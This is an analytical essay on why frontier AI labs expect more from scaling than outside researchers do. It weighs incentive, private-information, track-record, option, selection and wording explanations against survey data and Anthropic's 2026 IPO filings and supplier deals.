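# Why AI companies expect more from scaling than outside researchers do

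## What naive scaling means and which explanations compete

Scaling means improving an AI model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. The companies that train the most capable models have built their plans around scaling, and many of their leaders expect it to make AI much more capable. Researchers elsewhere are generally more doubtful. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling existing systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ, and this accounts for some of the disagreement.

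Both groups include accomplished scientists who have read many of the same papers. Observers have offered at least four explanations for why the groups expect such different results from scaling. Comparing them requires defining scaling and identifying which claim about it each side accepts.

### How developers train a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's parameters, and training is the process of finding good values for them. In the first and most general stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have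 had a higher probability. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a math problem.

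Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it at about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the text doubles the compute required.

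Developers track progress in training by the loss, which measures prediction error. In the units that Kaplan and colleagues used, a loss of 3 is about the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss to parameters, data or training compute. Each time the developer multiplies the model's size by a fixed factor, the loss falls by a fixed percentage, as long as data and compute keep up. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. That would reduce a loss of 3 to 2.85, or from 20 equally likely tokens to about 17. Ten doublings would make the model roughly a thousand times larger and leave about 59 percent of the original loss.

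This curve can encourage or discourage people. It is very regular, which appeals to anyone who has to justify a large budget in advance, but the gains require a lot of compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that steady gains in accuracy for OpenAI's model o1 took exponentially more compute, a pattern that computer scientists associate with brute force and the most naive methods. The regularity is also not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

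### Naive and broad scaling

Naive scaling means using more parameters, data and training compute with existing methods. Broad scaling means using more compute anywhere, including for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning when the model is in use.

The distinction hardly mattered for a decade, since most progress came from larger training runs, but it matters now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Its main example is the reasoning system, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more compute on every question. An executive who says that scaling still works may mean these methods, while a professor who says that scaling has reached its limits may mean only pretraining, so both could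 be right.

The boundary between scaling and new ideas is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The training methods behind reasoning systems were a new idea, but once they existed, adding compute to them was scaling again. Believers in scaling can therefore count reasoning systems as a success, while sceptics can take them as proof that scaling alone was not enough. More such cases seem likely. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects companies to seek new forms of scaling, because scaling gives established firms predictability and lets them exploit their lead in computing power. Automated research would be the extreme case, since new ideas would then depend on compute too.

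### Three claims about scaling

People who argue about scaling often treat three claims as one. The loss claim is that prediction error will keep falling as developers add parameters, data and compute. The capability claim is that models will keep getting better at tasks people care about. The sufficiency claim is that scaling alone will produce AGI.

The loss claim has the most direct support, though Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. The capability claim requires a further inference. *AI scaling myths*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity (the loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens) and do not settle what a "better" model is. Capability tests partly address this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict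 how useful a system will be in practice.

Most of the disagreement is about the sufficiency claim. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the question of whether the current trajectory will continue from the question of whether it leads to AGI. On their account, both camps expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will carry over to new kinds of problems, such as tasks that require causal reasoning or long chains of steps unlike anything in the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, find the predictability of scaling striking but see "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to AGI. A company that makes only the loss and capability claims therefore does not contradict an academic who denies only the sufficiency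 claim.

If scaled-up models become good enough at AI research, they might find the missing ideas themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a loop in which systems that are good at coding and research help to produce the next generation. Someone who accepts this argument can agree with sceptics that new ideas are necessary and still expect scaling to produce them. Sarma and colleagues also set out the reply that models built on current architectures may be unable to invent the architectures that would replace them, in which case people would have to make the breakthrough first.

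### Who disagrees with whom

The optimistic side consists mainly of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also includes the cloud companies that rent out computing at very large scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which owns DeepMind. Outside researchers are AI researchers who work for neither kind of company, whether at a university or another firm.

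*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. The interviews were about automating AI research rather than scaling, but they showed a familiar division between labs and universities. Most lab researchers saw a fairly clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often named obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. The interviewers invited 182 people, did not sample at random and spoke to only nine academics, so the study is more useful for suggesting explanations of the gap than for measuring it.

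Views vary both within AI companies and among outside researchers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). He told Big Technology that scaling existing ideas might or might not be enough, but that, if pushed, he would side with those who expect one or two more big innovations to be necessary. Yann LeCun, while still chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected outright the claim that scaling is enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called the years from 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

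Some academics are exceptions too. One professor told Field and colleagues that he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, given enough compute and effort. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of AI's most decorated scientists, warn publicly about the dangers of powerful AI. Their warnings imply that they consider powerful AI a serious prospect, but not that they expect naive scaling to produce it.

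### Four explanations and two rivals

The incentive explanation is that companies are optimistic because they profit when others believe in scaling. Kristian Kersting, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". A start-up founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed described labs that must raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations accordingly. In the cynical form of this explanation, executives say more than they believe, while in a milder form, people come to believe in scaling sincerely because their colleagues and shares depend on that belief. Evidence against the cynical form may not count against the milder one.

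According to the private-information explanation, companies are optimistic because their unpublished results justify it. Companies certainly have unpublished results. The public knows little about how they develop the most advanced models, and least about the models they use only internally. Sarma and colleagues note that the labs hold the best data on how much AI already speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures. But outsiders cannot check whether unpublished results justify the optimism, and a company whose results were unremarkable could offer the same justification just as easily.

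The track-record explanation is that companies are optimistic because scaling has repeatedly succeeded where sceptics predicted failure. TIME traces the record to 2017, when researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that more data and computing power brought mathematically predictable improvements across images, speech and text. AI firms then bet heavily on the pattern and benefited. A former lab scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember the objections of two and four years earlier, and that these "just turned out to be false". But most of this record is public, so the explanation must also account for academics who know it and remain sceptical. The interviews suggest that academic scepticism draws on decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, so the two sides may be extrapolating from different periods of history.

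The option explanation concerns companies' actions more than their beliefs. It holds that companies scale because a limited outlay lets them exploit a large gain if it comes, even if that gain is unlikely. Suppose a firm thinks scaling has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth 200. That chance is worth 20 on average, so the firm can sensibly stake 10 even though it thinks it will probably lose the money. Fear of a rival adds to the incentive, and Sarma and colleagues observe that a firm may spend because falling behind would be catastrophic, without having concluded that AGI is near. Anyone who infers the firm's beliefs from its spending will then overestimate its optimism.

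Any test of these four explanations has to rule out two rival explanations. One is selection, meaning that people who already believe in scaling are more likely to join, found or stay in companies that scale. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, suggested this to Barfield as a possible reason for the whole gap, and lab researchers in the interviews spoke of "deep believers" who move over from academia. Selection would produce a gap even if no one had changed their mind because of pay or private knowledge.

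The other competing explanation is that the two sides are answering different questions. A recorded conversation between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, supports this only in part. Barnett's forecast shifted by years depending on the milestone. He expected AI capable of driving 30 percent annual economic growth within 10 to 15 years, but put the growth itself at 20 years or more away, because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that the capability would bring it about. But the two colleagues also differed by a factor of about three on the same question. For growth above 5 percent a year, sustained for a couple of years, Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

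### What each explanation predicts

We can test these explanations where their predictions differ. It helps to look at engineers who understand the technology but neither work for a lab or cloud company nor own shares in one, and at people who leave a lab. It also helps to compare private remarks with public ones, and spending with stated beliefs.

| Explanation | Engineers without a stake | People who leave a lab | Private against public statements | Spending against stated belief |
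|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Less optimistic than lab staff with the same knowledge | Grow more cautious once their stake is gone | Private views more cautious; no difference if staff have persuaded themselves | Optimistic talk runs ahead of the money companies risk themselves |
| Private information | Doubtful until they see the unpublished results | Stay optimistic, at least while their knowledge is fresh | Private views as optimistic as public ones, or more so | Spending rises before published results would justify it |
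| Track record | Optimistic if they know the record well and give it weight | Stay optimistic until scaling visibly fails | No difference | Spending rises after public successes |
| Option | May doubt AGI and still approve of the spending | May doubt AGI and still defend the spending | Private odds can be low | Spending is high even where the stated odds are low |
| Selection | Divided already; the optimists apply to labs | Had more doubts than those who stayed, before they left | No difference | Spending matches belief |
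| Different questions | Answers follow the wording, not the employer | No change when the question stays the same | Differences vanish once the terms match | Apparent mismatches shrink once the terms match |

The private information and track record explanations both predict that people who leave a lab will stay optimistic. If they do, that counts against the incentive explanation but doesn't help decide between the other two. Engineers without a stake are more useful for that, because they can see the public record but not the unpublished results. People who leave are also an imperfect test of incentives, because they may keep their shares or acquire the opposite stake. Transformer describes researchers who left frontier companies to build alternatives to today's language models, and whose new ventures stand to gain if scaling falls short.

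The explanations can all be partly true, even of the same person. An engineer might join a lab because she believes in scaling, see results there that strengthen her belief, and own shares in the lab that make the belief harder to give up.

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. A drug company profits when doctors trust its drug, but the drug may still work, and it takes a trial to find out. This applies to the sceptics as much as to the labs, because academic doubt also has social causes. One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

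## What surveys show about the size of the gap

Surveys measure the views of outside researchers much better than those of people at AI companies. Several research teams have asked AI researchers whether existing methods are enough to produce AGI or something comparably ambitious. Many respondents work at universities, and few frontier-lab employees take part. Estimating the size of the gap therefore requires comparing outside researchers' survey answers with public statements by the leaders of a few companies.

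### How many researchers doubt that scaling is enough

The best-known figure, the 76 percent who doubted that scaling would produce AGI, comes from a survey that AAAI (2025) published in March in a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, 67 percent were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19 percent worked in corporate research. The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches" of every kind, although The Decoder reported the result under a headline about language models. Someone who expected AGI to come from scaled-up vision or robotics systems would therefore have had no reason to express doubt.

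That figure may rest on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to comment on. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 percent answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, they numbered between about 150 and 260, and were presumably the people most interested in the subject.

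Many in the AAAI community also favour methods other than neural networks. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. People who hold that view have almost ruled out reaching human-level reasoning by scaling neural networks alone. A sample of machine-learning specialists might be less sceptical of scaling.

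*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of a sample closer to that description, which found a similar level of doubt. This survey is separate from the interviews by Field and colleagues. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning (ML) conference, and reported 111 responses, all from before January 2025. Only 27 percent agreed that "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", and the average answer was 2.54 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That definition sets a high bar for agreement, but the phrase "existing ML paradigms" lowers it, because it can cover broad scaling as well as naive scaling.

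An older survey shows that the doubt predates ChatGPT. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, 73 percent of them in academia and 22 percent in industry. Only 17 percent agreed or weakly agreed that, given computing power and data that could come to exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing ..." would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

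This statement is about language problems and doesn't mention AGI, but it is a version of the sufficiency claim. Respondents to the same survey answered differently about progress, with 57 percent agreeing that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. So at least roughly 40 percent of those who took a side thought that scaled-up models were bringing AGI closer but that scaling existing techniques would leave some important problems unsolved.

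Agreement was 17 percent in one sample and 27 percent in another, and in the third, at most 24 percent did not call success unlikely. The questions differ too much to show a trend. But in all three samples, which were recruited in different ways, roughly a quarter of respondents or fewer thought scaling would be sufficient.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, respondents predicted that 47 percent would agree with the scaling statement, but only 17 percent did, the largest error in the survey. They also overestimated support for scaling elsewhere, predicting that 58 percent would say the field focuses too much on scaling up models when 72 percent did.

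The scoring method does not explain an error of this size. Respondents picked a range 20 points wide, and each pick counted as the midpoint of its range, so a correct prediction of 17 percent counted as 10. Response bias might account for some of the error. The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the 6,323 people who qualified, and 37 percent of them had heard of the survey through Twitter. But the true figure among all qualifying researchers could be 47 percent only if those who disagreed were about four times as likely to respond as those who agreed.

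Michael and colleagues point out that because of mistakes like this, a young researcher may drop a topic she considers important, thinking her field does not value it, and people spend effort defending positions most of their colleagues already hold. Such mistakes also distort the apparent gap between labs and outsiders. Someone who judged expert opinion in 2022 by the conversation online would have seen two camps of similar size, when only about one specialist in six accepted the strong claim for scaling. A lab employee or an investor could sincerely have believed that half the field agreed with her. People could therefore be this optimistic without having unpublished data or being dishonest, although the survey did not test whether people in labs made this mistake more often than anyone else.

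### Whether people in industry answer differently

If working for a company were enough to make people optimistic about scaling, industry respondents in general should be more confident than academics. The pooled figures cannot show whether they are. In the AAAI survey, 19 percent of respondents work in corporate research, and 24 percent did not call success unlikely. Those totals would allow every corporate researcher to be in the 24 percent, but they would also allow corporate researchers to be as doubtful as everyone else.

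The NLP survey offers some indirect evidence about the gap on scaling. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their answers. None links job sector to the scaling statement, so any such correlation was no stronger than the weakest on the list, 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A gap of around 15 points on scaling could still have just missed the list, because a 17-point gap between the sectors on whether the field should draw more on other disciplines produced a correlation of 0.21. Even with a 15-point gap, about seven in ten industry respondents would have rejected the scaling statement. The sectors differed more on whether private firms had too much influence on the field, with 82 percent of academics agreeing, compared with 58 percent of industry respondents.

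Field compares the groups directly. The table shows each group's average agreement on the five-point scale. The group sizes are inferred from the averages, which only certain sizes could produce.

| Statement | Safety researchers (about 7) | Academics (about 55) | Industry (about 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
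| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Industry respondents to Field's survey were, if anything, slightly less confident than academics that existing methods can produce AGI, but the groups were very small. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, close to the 87 reported to have reached the last third of the questionnaire. With 14 people in one group and 55 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.7 points, so the survey would probably have missed a noticeable difference in either direction.

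The result for AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, is harder to attribute to chance. Their average is 1.17 points above that of academics, or about two and a half standard errors. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they may not represent the wider profession. Still, commercial incentives don't easily explain their answers, since they have no models to sell and are the group most worried about what such models might do. They could have a different incentive, because their field becomes more important if AGI is near. But selection seems a simpler explanation, as people who expect present methods to lead to AGI have the strongest reason to take up safety work.

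The largest comparison comes from LEAP, a forecasting panel of experts who have answered a new set of questions about AI roughly every month since June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel had 339 members in its first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Members receive about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy, so they have a reason to report what they really expect.

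Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5 percent. They conclude that the groups expect similar futures, which raises questions about the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast gains.

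The finding is good evidence about industry as a whole but weak evidence about frontier labs, because only 20 of the 76 industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia. Even if a randomly chosen member of those 20 would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen computer scientist 75 percent of the time, a randomly chosen member of the whole industry group would do so only about 57 percent of the time if the other 56 answered as computer scientists do. With 76 people on each side, a standard test would miss a difference that small roughly 70 percent of the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power.

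Experts on the panel disagree widely. Across the questions that let members express uncertainty, differences between experts account for 51 percent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. When asked whether, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems), a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter put it below 30 percent. Experts' professional fields explain very little of this disagreement.

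The surveys show no sign of a large divide between industry and universities. The interviews by Field and colleagues did include lab researchers and found a division, though among only 25 people. Any divide seems to separate the frontier labs and a few communities close to them, such as AI safety, from other researchers. That counts against the incentive explanation if it means that a corporate salary is enough to make someone expect more from scaling. Incentives could still explain the views of people whose shares, careers and friendships depend on one of a handful of companies.

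### How far the panel stands from the lab leaders

LEAP's experts expect much slower progress than the lab leaders who have forecast human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues base this conclusion mainly on a question with three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A moderate scenario lies between them. On average, the experts gave 23 percent to the rapid scenario and 28 percent to the slow one.

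The 23 percent is a predicted share of votes, though Murphy and colleagues call it a chance. They asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could therefore still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

An expected vote share of 23 percent could correspond to a lower or higher probability of rapid progress, depending on how accurately the panel would judge whether it had happened. If 80 percent of members would recognise rapid progress when it had occurred, and 10 percent would see it when it had not, the probability would be about 19 percent. If those shares were 60 percent and 2 percent, it would be about 36 percent.

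The general public's answers are another reason for caution. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public, who expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparable forecasts. Yet they gave the rapid scenario 26 percent, more than the experts did. This may be because people who are unsure how others will vote spread their answers more evenly over the three options, which would push a low figure up towards a third.

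Using a panel of judges is reasonable, because nobody can measure whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer or whether AI progress as a whole has been rapid. Elsewhere, Murphy and colleagues describe the same question as asking for the probability that panelists will choose a scenario, and some respondents may have understood it that way. The comparison with lab leaders also draws on questions that don't ask for vote shares. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent by the end of 2030. That is less than the 6.8 percent the recent trend would give, but far from the replacement of all jobs by then, a prediction Elon Musk has endorsed. The median expert also put the chance of AI solving or substantially helping with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 at 20 percent.

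These comparisons are still loose. Murphy and colleagues say they cannot match the leaders' claims directly to LEAP questions, and white-collar employment depends on much besides AI. It is also unclear whether the leaders' expectations are typical of their own staff. If most lab employees expect about what the panel expects, the gap is between a few executives and nearly everyone else, but if they agree with their leaders, it is between the labs and the rest of the field. The incentive explanation, at least in its cynical form, would be more plausible in the first case, because executives have the most to gain from optimistic talk. We cannot tell which case is real from the answers of twenty lab and chip-company employees, which are grouped with those of others in industry.

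LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. They are a useful check on the experts because their expertise is in forecasting rather than AI. In 69 percent of the comparable forecasts they did not differ detectably from the experts, while they expected less progress in 26 percent and more in only 4 percent. Good forecasters who know the public record apparently do not arrive at the lab leaders' dates. This might be evidence that the record does not justify those dates, but in an earlier tournament both superforecasters and experts significantly underestimated how far AI would have come by 2025.

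The published LEAP questions are about how fast AI will advance by any means, not whether scaling is sufficient, so an expert could expect rapid progress because she anticipates new ideas. But the panelists' written explanations show that scaling is part of the dispute. One panelist who thought rapid progress likely argued from scaling's track record, citing a "steep scaling curve" in which larger models, more data and more compute had brought rapid gains. Panelists who expected slow progress commonly said that even the moderate scenario would take "a massive paradigm shift in AI technology".

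### Who is missing and how wording changes the answers

The people whose answers would be most informative are the least likely to respond. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of those whom Murphy and colleagues invited to LEAP but only 8 percent of those who answered. Overall, 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals in the pool took part, compared with 61 of the 719 computer scientists. Murphy and colleagues gave the under-represented groups more weight, which left their main results unchanged. But this correction works only if the lab employees who answered think like those who did not. Employees who have seen striking unpublished results may be less free or less willing to take part in an outside survey, in which case the survey would be missing the answers that could support the private-information explanation.

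Response bias can also favour optimists. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI, made up 14 percent of those invited to LEAP but 28 percent of respondents. Reweighting again made no meaningful difference. Murphy and colleagues also cite a survey published in 2018 by AI Impacts, a research group that polls authors at machine-learning conferences. Its respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and both traits were associated with earlier forecasts for human-level AI.

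In a later AI Impacts survey, published in 2024, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave the same chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The figures combine respondents from all kinds of employer, so they cannot show whether labs and universities differ. But a change of wording can produce a larger gap than most of those that people attribute to incentives or inside knowledge.

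The AAAI answers are also vague, because "unlikely" has no fixed value. One respondent may mean 5 percent by it and another 30 percent. A professor who calls it unlikely that scaling will produce AGI may therefore hold the same view as an executive who gives it a 25 percent chance.

Even a survey with a perfect sample and perfect wording would not show what causes the gap. To separate the effects of incentives, private information and selection, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they join or leave a lab. They could in principle do this with a panel like LEAP, if enough of its members made such a move.

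All of these answers also predate the models of 2026. The NLP researchers replied before ChatGPT existed, Field's respondents before 2025, and the AAAI respondents by early 2025. The LEAP forecasts date from 2025. Someone who doubted existing methods in 2024 may have changed her mind since, or may have decided that the methods that succeeded were different from the ones she doubted. Murphy and colleagues plan to start repeating earlier questions in the panel's second year, which will show whether the same experts revise their forecasts as the models improve.

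## What company statements and commercial ties show

Employees of frontier labs seldom answer surveys, but the labs sometimes have to disclose their finances. Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that described its suppliers, debts and owners. It was the first frontier AI company to go public, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The filing shows who gains when people believe in scaling, and roughly how much. Establishing whether those gains shape what companies believe or say is harder, and requires comparing firms in different positions.

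### How belief in scaling pays

Cloud companies sell the computing power that scaling requires, so a lab that trains a larger model becomes a bigger customer. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Part of that sum is probably cancellable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion since late 2025, and that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that amount.

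The cloud companies also own shares in Anthropic, which is their customer. Amazon holds 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, worth about $159 billion and $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. When other investors become more optimistic about Anthropic, both companies can report a profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after a funding round (Fortune, 2026).

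Labs need capital that only expected progress can justify. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in commitments due within a year of September 2026, which is more than its annual revenue would be at the third-quarter rate ($17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year). It can cover the difference by growing or by drawing on its ample funds from investors, who bought in at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, about 22 times that annual revenue. They would have had little reason to pay so much if they expected models to stop improving.

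High costs may also keep rivals out. If only enormous training runs produce useful models, few firms can compete, and established labs benefit when investors believe this and decline to fund newcomers. But this barrier seems weak. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, and the Chinese firm Moonshot sells a model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A lab whose rivals catch up this quickly has to keep buying compute to stay ahead, which makes it more dependent on investors.

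Finally, the people who make the forecasts own shares in their companies. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Employees also hold equity, and some have pledged theirs to charity. A pledge removes much of the personal gain, but the employee still has a reason to want a high share price because the charity would receive more.

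The commercial interests of cloud companies and lab investors depend on the capability claim, but not strictly on the sufficiency claim. A cloud company earns rent whether or not its customers ever build AGI, and an investor in a lab can do well if models merely become more useful. But Anthropic's pitch comes close to the sufficiency claim. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the filing implies a potential market of $40 trillion, the estimated value of all the knowledge work done in the world in 2025.

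### Suppliers that finance their customers

In several deals, money passes from a supplier to a lab and back. The table lists Anthropic's main ties. Its figures for Google, Microsoft and the firms that rent out Nvidia chips come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Those for Amazon and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

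| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to buy | The supplier's other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion of computing by April 2036 | Owns 14.7 percent, or 23.8 percent if it converted all its notes into shares; resells Claude |
| Google | $111 billion of computing | Owns 13.7 percent; has promised up to $30 billion more; resells Claude |
| Microsoft | $31 billion of computing | Bought shares alongside the public offering |
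| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion of computing, into 2029 | Its parent, SpaceX, is probably a large customer |
| Nvidia | Up to $86 billion to rent its chips from two smaller firms | Bought shares alongside the public offering |
| Broadcom | Chips that Anthropic rents | Finances the rent with $42 billion of notes; bought shares alongside the public offering |

The Broadcom deal is the clearest case of a supplier funding its customer. The notes, worth up to $42 billion, cover Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9 percent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic drew the full amount at once and interest compounded yearly, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Amazon has a similar arrangement, a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity,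 according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Seven technology companies, most of them suppliers, also bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the offering price.

OpenAI has comparable ties. In September 2025 Nvidia announced it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres that use Nvidia's chips. A month later Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI's restructured business, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

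Such deals give suppliers a reason to talk up scaling, because their sales depend on a customer they have financed. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers, which many observers believe are SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay, and promised revenue that never arrives.

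The deals are also evidence of what suppliers believe, since a lender loses money if its customer fails. Their terms suggest moderate confidence. Broadcom charges 9 percent, and thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt seems to trade at a similar rate, 8.5 percent. Google can make its $30 billion of further funding depend on revenue targets. A supplier with inside knowledge that scaling would succeed might not need that condition, although any careful lender would ask for it. The cloud companies also can't simply tell Anthropic what to say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that shares held mainly by "strategic business partners" carry no votes, while a company set up by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

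### Three routes from interest to optimism

People with a financial interest in scaling could be publicly optimistic about it because they deliberately exaggerate (the cynical form of the incentive explanation) or because their interests shape what they believe (the milder form). Selective publication of results could have the same effect. The best evidence of exaggeration would be internal forecasts that fall short of public ones, or executives who sell their shares while praising the company. Anthropic's co-founders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering for about $2 billion, a little over 1 percent of what they owned. That fits sincere belief better than a plan to cash in, but it is only modest evidence because heavy selling by the founders on the first day would have scared off buyers.

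*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) showed how easily motivated belief arises. Pairs of participants read the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident, took the roles of plaintiff and defendant, and predicted a real judge's award, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants when participants knew their roles before reading, but only about $7,000 more when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how participants read the evidence, despite the bonus.

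A lab employee who studies training results after receiving shares is in a similar position. If owning shares biases how she interprets the results, her private forecasts will match her public ones, and both will be too high. Her forecasts from before she had a stake would help rule out selection, but to rule out good private information, researchers would also need to know whether her later forecasts came true.

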